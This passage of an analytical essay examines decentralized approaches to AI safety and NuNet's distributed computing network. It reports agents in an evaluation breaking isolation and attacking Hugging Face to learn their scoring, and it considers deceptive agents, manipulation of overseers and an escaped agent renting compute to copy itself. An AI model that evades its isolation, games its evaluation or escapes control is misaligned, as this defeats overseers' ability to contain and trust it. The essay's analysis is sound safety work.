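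Openness is riskier. Openness helps when communities copy what is good for them and for others, but harmful things can spread well too. In evolution, success means leaving more copies, so a pandemic virus is very successful. Hammond and colleagues warn that competition could favour AI agents that are aggressive or deceptive, as it may have favoured such traits in humans. A filter at the edge of each community would help only if the community could recognize the danger and wanted to keep it out, and a community that profits from deceiving outsiders has no reason to filter out deception.

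Veitas and Weinbaum also write that the specific characteristics of future agents "do not matter", because interactions shape society much more. An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which Hammond and colleagues describe, suggests otherwise. Populations of language models played a repeated cooperation game, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude models cooperated about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 models started at about 70% and declined, while Gemini models were often below 60%. The models are now old and the game was simple, but populations of different models behaved quite differently under the same rules.

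### Whether the failures are survivable

The fourth premise is the weakest. Evolution's gains have come with the extinction of most species that ever lived. Losing one species does little harm to life as a whole, but that species could be humanity. Veitas and Weinbaum say that each level of a living system gets its antifragility from the "local fragility" of the elements below it, and in a society some of those elements are people.

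Their own account of fragility makes the problem worse. They warn that one person of modest means could build a nuclear device or develop a lethal biological agent. If local shocks now spread around the world, as they also warn, an experiment of that kind might not stay local.

The expected-profit calculation also stops being a good guide when a single failure can end all the experiments. If each of 10,000 experiments has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all is

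$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%$$

however much the successful ones bring in. The contrast between height and wealth is relevant here too. If the sizes of disasters follow the same pattern as fortunes, a long record of survivable accidents tells us little about the worst one to come.

Veitas and Weinbaum concede part of this, writing that their vision "does not promise or assume a peaceful and safe world for every individual" but does safeguard "the continuity of intelligence expansion". A future in which machines flourished and humans died out could meet that standard.

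People could also lose out without any sudden disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and audiences. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions may have less reason to serve people's interests. This could happen in a diverse society with no central controller, and competition might speed it up, since any group that kept humans in charge could fall behind.

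A defender of Veitas and Weinbaum can reply that control may be fatal as well. If one government or one AI ran the whole world and made a terrible mistake, nobody outside it could correct the mistake. That is a good reason to avoid a single controller, but not to leave every activity uncontrolled. A society could welcome experiments in software, schooling and ways of living while banning experiments with pandemic pathogens. The phrase "wherever possible" leaves room for such a ban, but someone would have to enforce the ban everywhere, and distributed social governance gives nobody that role.

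### Setting and checking goals

The more common approach to AI safety is to specify how a system should behave, train it accordingly and test it before release. Its great advantage is that a developer can look for some dangers without predicting the society the system will enter. For example, a developer can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and retrain or withhold it if it does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, note that this approach makes sense if AGI first arrives as a single system built by one institution.

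Weinbaum and Veitas think a system's values keep forming as it interacts with the world. If so, passing a test once is not enough, which is a reason to keep testing the system after release and to limit what it can do in the meantime.

Checking each system's goals has limits, though. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents can faithfully serve their owners and still come into conflict when the owners' interests differ. People also disagree about which goals to set. In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues doubt that people will ever converge on one set of values. They propose that AI systems adapt to different communities, under several overlapping centres of authority. Their proposal is close to a world of views and is compatible with checking how each system behaves.

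### Many agents with safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to a modern version of the safety case for many intelligences. They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent on its own. To write a financial report, for instance, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a coordinator assigns the work and combines the results. Such a system might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate the visible exchanges between agents instead of trying to align a hidden thought process.

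But they would put the agents in a controlled market, separated from the open internet and critical infrastructure, rather than leave them to organize themselves. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legally responsible owner and would have to meet individual safety standards before joining. Barriers inside the market would restrict which agents could contact each other. If activity rose suspiciously fast, circuit breakers would slow or halt it until someone had investigated. Human overseers could step in, and regulators would assign liability and discourage dangerous concentrations of computing power.

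This keeps the modularity Veitas and Weinbaum want and adds the enforcement they leave out. It may still fail. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the humans who check its actions. Careful agents may also be slower and more expensive, and so lose business to reckless ones. And layers of defence help much less if a shared flaw makes them all fail.

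In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel raises another problem with having no gatekeeper, which is that someone could copy a small part of a decentralized AI network and turn it into a harmful AGI. He thinks the right infrastructure can make this hard, partly through multi-party computing, which lets several participants compute something together without revealing their data to one another. His solution still relies on safeguards that someone has designed in advance.

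### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation organized themselves and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

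The obvious reading of the attack is that self-organization without adequate safeguards is dangerous. The agents coordinated on a large scale against the testers' intentions, and open communication helped a harmful project spread. The attack is also a warning about goals, because someone who checked only the agents' assigned task might not have foreseen this motive.

A defender of the world of views could answer that these agents were never diverse. They came from one developer and probably shared much of their training, so the third premise gives no reason to expect their failures to stay local. On this reading, the incident shows the danger of relying on many copies of similar minds. Some agents didn't join the attack, so the group wasn't completely uniform, but that didn't prevent the break-in.

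Both readings could be right. But the second does little to support replacing control with self-organization, because diversity may not appear without help. Copying an existing model is much cheaper than training a different one, so someone might have to require variety or pay for it. The incident also shows that agents that are supposed to be isolated may not be. A better test of the third premise would compare how far harmful projects spread among agents from several developers and among agents from a single developer, in a similar but securely contained environment.

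## Decentralized AI in practice: offer networks, SingularityNET and NuNet

Veitas has also tried to build systems that organize themselves, first at SingularityNET and then at NuNet. The developers of both have had to deal with practical questions that the theory papers leave open, such as who pays whom and who holds the keys. Neither system is an AGI, and Veitas didn't set either up to test the world of views.

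### The case made at SingularityNET

SingularityNET has run a marketplace for AI services since 2017. Developers offer programs there, and one program can pay another, as a translation service might pay a speech-recognition service to transcribe a recording. Goertzel hopes that general intelligence can grow out of many such programs with different owners. He also thinks this would be safer than an AGI controlled by one company or government, which could use it for narrow ends.

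A market mostly produces what customers will pay for. People pay for translation, but it is less clear who would pay to join thousands of narrow programs into a general mind, or to protect people who aren't customers. Besides running its marketplace, SingularityNET is deliberately trying to design an AGI through Hyperon, the successor to Goertzel's OpenCog software.

Veitas's work in this area centred on offer networks, the exchange system he simulated in his thesis. Goertzel proposed the idea and Veitas turned it into software. The other links between the two men are mainly institutional, through the thesis and NuNet.

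### Trading in loops

An offer network is a way to trade without money. Suppose A has x and wants y, B has y and wants z, and C has z and wants x. No two of them can trade, because in each pair only one person has what the other wants. All three can trade at once if A gives x to C, C gives z to B, and B gives y to A.

Loops like this greatly increase the number of possible trades. Imagine a market of n people and m kinds of goods, where each person has one random item and wants another. The expected number of loops with L people in them is roughly

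$$\frac{(n/m)^L}{L}$$

With 10,000 people and 1,000 kinds of goods, an average of ten people want any given item. Very few people can make a direct swap, but a typical person belongs to about ten possible five-person trading loops.

| People in the loop | Possible loops in the market | Possible loops per person | Routes one person would have to check |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50 | 0.01 | 10 |
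| 3 | 333 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Many of these loops overlap, so only some can go ahead. Longer loops are also more likely to fail. If each person has a 95% chance of delivering, a loop of five succeeds only 77% of the time.

The difficulty is finding the loops. SingularityNET's *Implementation* sets the goal of finding the exchanges that best satisfy the most people, and describes two ways to pursue it. A central computer can collect every offer and request and match them all together. Or the participants can search for themselves. A's program looks for someone who wants A's x and finds C, then looks for someone who wants C's z and finds B, who offers the y that A wants.

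For the market in the table, a central computer can match people in seconds using standard methods. It only has to assign items to people who want them so that everyone who gives something also receives something. Matching gets much harder if the loops have to be short, as in kidney exchanges, where surgeons often operate on everyone in a loop at about the same time. No known method is guaranteed to find the best set of short loops quickly in a large market.

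Local search has to check many more routes, as the last column shows, unless the programs can guess which ones are promising. But nobody has to hand all their information to one operator, who might favour some traders or go out of business. Local search may also work better when offers change faster than a central computer can collect them.

In *Experiment #1*, the offer network developers write that the short answer to which method is better is "it depends", and that they want to find out which conditions favour each. They also argue that centralized computation is a special case of decentralized computation. Their argument relies on non-determinism, which means that a program may have several possible next steps instead of one. This makes the decentralized model more general, but not necessarily more powerful, because an ordinary computer can simulate such a program by trying each path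 in turn. That may take much longer, so the practical question is still which method is faster.

*Decentralized computing in OfferNet(s)* presents barter as a simplified setting for studying whether open-ended intelligence can emerge in a computer. Veitas's simulations can help compare search methods, but a real market would also have to deal with people who lie about their goods or fail to deliver.

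### How NuNet is meant to work

NuNet applies the matching idea to computing power, but it reintroduces money. Once everyone accepts a token as payment, A can sell x to anyone who wants it and buy y from someone else, without anyone having to find a loop. That makes matching much easier, but someone has to issue the token and control how many exist.

In its whitepaper, NuNet (2021) presents its network as an alternative to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the other companies that dominate cloud computing. It criticizes these companies for keeping computing and data in separate silos, and says that a single training run for an advanced AI model can cost millions of dollars, more than most researchers and small businesses can afford. Meanwhile, many computers and phones sit idle.

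Suppose a researcher wants to classify a million photographs. Under the 2021 design, the job would go roughly as follows:

1. Owners of computers, phones and servers publish what their machines can do and what they charge, if anything. Owners of data and AI programs do the same.
2. The researcher publishes what the job needs and bids for it.
3. A "network operations agent", which is a program that organizes work for others, chooses a set of machines, data and software that fits the job.
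4. It connects them in a temporary network, called an ad-hoc service mesh, in which every part may have a different owner.
5. The agent checks that the work was done and sees that each owner gets paid in tokens.

The organizing programs could become a new kind of middleman, but NuNet wanted them to sell their own services in the market too. In NuNet's *An Ecosystem of Adaptive Decentralized Computations*, any agent with enough money and computing power can become a "meta-agent" that organizes others. NuNet expected networks of these agents to organize themselves into increasingly complex forms, which closely resembles the theory's strata of agents built from other agents. The need for money and computing power also favors agents that are already rich, so the market could end up with a few large organizers.

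Veitas stayed closely involved in the design. An account named kabir.kbr, evidently his, maintains NuNet's *Platform Yellowpaper*, a technical document that revises the whitepaper's ideas. The current software uses both main components of his thesis, actors and graph computing. NuNet's *Technology* describes each machine as a node that can search the network for others that meet its requirements, with no central database of offers. The search is "biased", meaning it favours some links over others, which saves time but could miss a good match.

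The software is also designed for machines whose owners don't trust one another. It authenticates each message separately, and a machine can do only what it has permission to do. These precautions are sensible, and more specific than anything in *A World of Views*. Some central record-keeping is still useful, and users who want to see what is happening across many machines can send their logs to a shared database, including one in the cloud.

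### What NuNet has delivered

One of NuNet's early projects was for Cardano, a blockchain whose ledger is kept by many independent operators. NuNet's proposal cited a 2020 analysis that found four hosting companies, led by DigitalOcean and Amazon, controlled about 57% of Cardano's infrastructure. NuNet proposed to let operators use computers supplied by the community instead of these companies' machines, and offered a demonstration by Veitas of the part it had already built.

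Cardano's Catalyst programme funded the project in its seventh round. NuNet's *Decentralized SPO Computing* lists the planned functions, including a secure sandbox on the owner's device, remote access for the operator, data storage and payment in tokens. The planned demonstration was limited to a user installing the software, adding a computer and listing the other machines on the network. The project page still marks the milestone as open, but the work may have been finished without anyone updating the page.

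NuNet took more than four years to get from the whitepaper to a public network. In an undated milestone table, NuNet listed its first public main network as "scheduled, not yet planned in detail". A public network with a working token economy also still needed detailed planning. Integration with Hyperon was waiting for outside input, so NuNet was not yet the computing base for SingularityNET's own AGI project.

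NuNet announced that its network went live on 2 March 2026. Users can now add their machines, run jobs on other people's and pay in NuNet's token, NTX. The company has a team of about 15, eight of them working on core development, and its partners include a data centre business and a European smart-housing project that aims to cut electricity costs by about 30%. But NuNet's account of the launch gives no figures for connected machines, completed jobs or paying customers, and a launch on its own is weak evidence that people find the network useful. NuNet's technology page still describes the network on its public dashboard as "currently testnet", though the page may be out of date.

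### Could idle devices train 10,000 models a year?

NuNet has much larger ambitions. It expects the world to have more than 30 billion connected household and industrial devices and 19 billion mobile devices by 2029. It says that coordinating their idle time would supply about 3×10²¹ FLOPS, enough to train 10,000 AI models a year, each comparable to today's most advanced language models.

FLOPS normally means arithmetic operations per second. A year has about 3.16×10⁷ seconds, so the total would be

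$$3\times10^{21} \times 3.16\times10^{7} \approx 9.5\times10^{28}$$

operations a year, or about 10²⁵ for each of the 10,000 models. That was close to the frontier in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2×10²⁵ operations to train. But Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5×10²⁶. At that size, the idle devices could train about 190 models a year, even if none of their computing power went to waste.

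Much of this computing power would be wasted. The claim implies that about 4.9 million devices would work on each model for a year, each contributing an average of 60 billion operations per second. Many connected devices are thermostats, sensors and light bulbs, which are far slower than that. Phones are much faster, but running them at full speed makes them hot and drains their batteries.

Memory and communication are bigger obstacles. A model with 100 billion parameters takes about 200 gigabytes in a common format, far more than a phone can hold in working memory. Developers could split the model across many phones, but the phones would then have to exchange data at every training step. Even if each phone could hold the whole model, sending a full copy of its changes over a 10-megabit-per-second connection would take about 44 hours.

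DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces this traffic by having each group of machines train its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing what has changed. Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. The training took roughly 6×10²² operations, less than 1% of what NuNet's claim allows for each model, and used up to 112 high-end Nvidia chips, which are very different from idle phones.

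Training over the internet works, but this only weakly supports NuNet's claim. The network looks better suited to jobs that divide into small, separate pieces, like classifying photographs, or that need to run near a robot or a sensor. If only 1% of the claimed computing power were usable for training, it could still train about two models the size of Grok 4 each year, but reaching even 1% would require a very large number of people to join.

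### The September 2026 theft

NuNet lists "no single point of failure" among the benefits of its design. In September 2026, an attacker found one in its token.

NuNet and SingularityNET belong to the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which White, in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects*, describes as a group of crypto projects devoted to decentralized AGI. Over one weekend, a single attacker attacked both projects and a third member, Fetch.ai. *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026) relies largely on an investigation by the blockchain data company Bitquery. It reports that the attacker took 8.7 million of Fetch.ai's FET tokens and created 400 million of NuNet's NTX tokens at almost the same time. Hours later, the attacker used SingularityNET's bridge to create 900 million of its AGIX tokens and 500 million each of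 two other projects' tokens.

A bridge lets people move tokens between blockchains. It locks or destroys tokens on one chain, and a message signed with a trusted key then allows the same number to be released or created on the other. The receiving chain can check that the signature is valid, but usually not that anyone deposited the tokens. According to Rekt, a publication that covers crypto thefts, the attacker had got into SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure, and the false AGIX deposits carried valid signatures. The attacker created the NTX directly, without using a bridge.

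The theft brought in about $2.25 million, more than half of it from the FET tokens, which were genuine. The 2.3 billion counterfeit tokens sold for about $420,000 because there were too few buyers, and half a billion of one kind sold for $30. But their sudden appearance made the prices of the affected tokens collapse, which matters to anyone who rents out a computer on NuNet for payment in NTX, even if the attacker never touched that computer.

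Toon and White report stolen and counterfeit tokens, but no hijacked machines or interrupted computing jobs. The software that matches jobs to machines is separate from the token, so it could have kept working throughout. But the attacker reached beyond the tokens. Bitquery found that someone had first emptied 16 wallets, four of which it had previously linked to SingularityNET or NuNet staff, and the attacker later took almost $290,000 from a payroll contract. When Toon's article appeared, most of the signing keys were still unchanged.

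The computing network may therefore have no central point of failure even though NTX, the token that pays for it, has one. Whoever could create NTX had a power that ordinary participants lacked, however many machines were connected. The alliance's members also failed together despite being separate projects, and this kind of shared weakness undermines the argument from diversity.

A token's code can reduce the risk in standard ways, by limiting how many new tokens anyone can create in a day or requiring several people to approve each batch. Suppose three of five keys are needed and each has a 5% chance of being stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least three is about 0.1%. But if all five keys are in the same cloud account, they are no safer than one key against a thief who gets into that account. Decentralization therefore requires storing the keys separately,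 which outsiders may find hard to check.

### Spreading out computing power

If networks like NuNet grow, they will affect who can build powerful AI and who can regulate it. Veitas's complaint that big technology companies can shut out competitors has some merit, since a developer who relies on a rival's data centres can lose access or face higher prices. Cheap computing from many owners would give universities, small companies and poorer countries another option. It would also make it harder for one government to cut off a group it dislikes.

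The same features could weaken regulation. Training a frontier model currently takes huge numbers of specialized chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, so regulators know roughly where to look. They can also use the amount of computing as a simple threshold. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. NuNet's claim works out to about that many operations for each of its 10,000 models.

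A developer might be able to reach the threshold with gaming graphics cards instead of phones. A good card might manage 5×10¹³ useful operations per second. At that rate, about 6,300 cards could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year. Slow connections would raise the number, perhaps by a lot, but gamers own many millions of such cards. No building would stand out, and each owner might see only a small part of the job. The developer would still be legally responsible, but regulators might not know who the developer was.

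NuNet raises a further problem because it is designed for software as much as for people. NuNet writes that "the workload itself locates and secures the resources it needs." That is convenient for a company whose robot needs extra computing power for a few seconds. But an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control, and had some money, could use the same service to rent machines and run copies of itself, without having to break into anything.

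NuNet could help an investigator because participants sign contracts cryptographically and token payments can leave a public record. But a signature proves only that someone or something used a particular key, not who or what it was. Tomašev and colleagues' proposal to tie every agent to a legally responsible owner would largely solve this problem. It would also require someone to check identities and exclude those who refused, which is hard to reconcile with a network that anyone can join.

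For now, dispersed computing probably helps small developers more than it limits the largest ones, who own the fastest chips and can connect them at speeds the internet can't match. The more immediate regulatory risk also comes from small groups. Adapting an existing open model for a harmful purpose takes far less computing than training a new one, so a group could use a network like NuNet for this long before the network could support frontier training. But such a group could already do much of this work on a few rented machines, which rules that track only the largest data centres would also miss.
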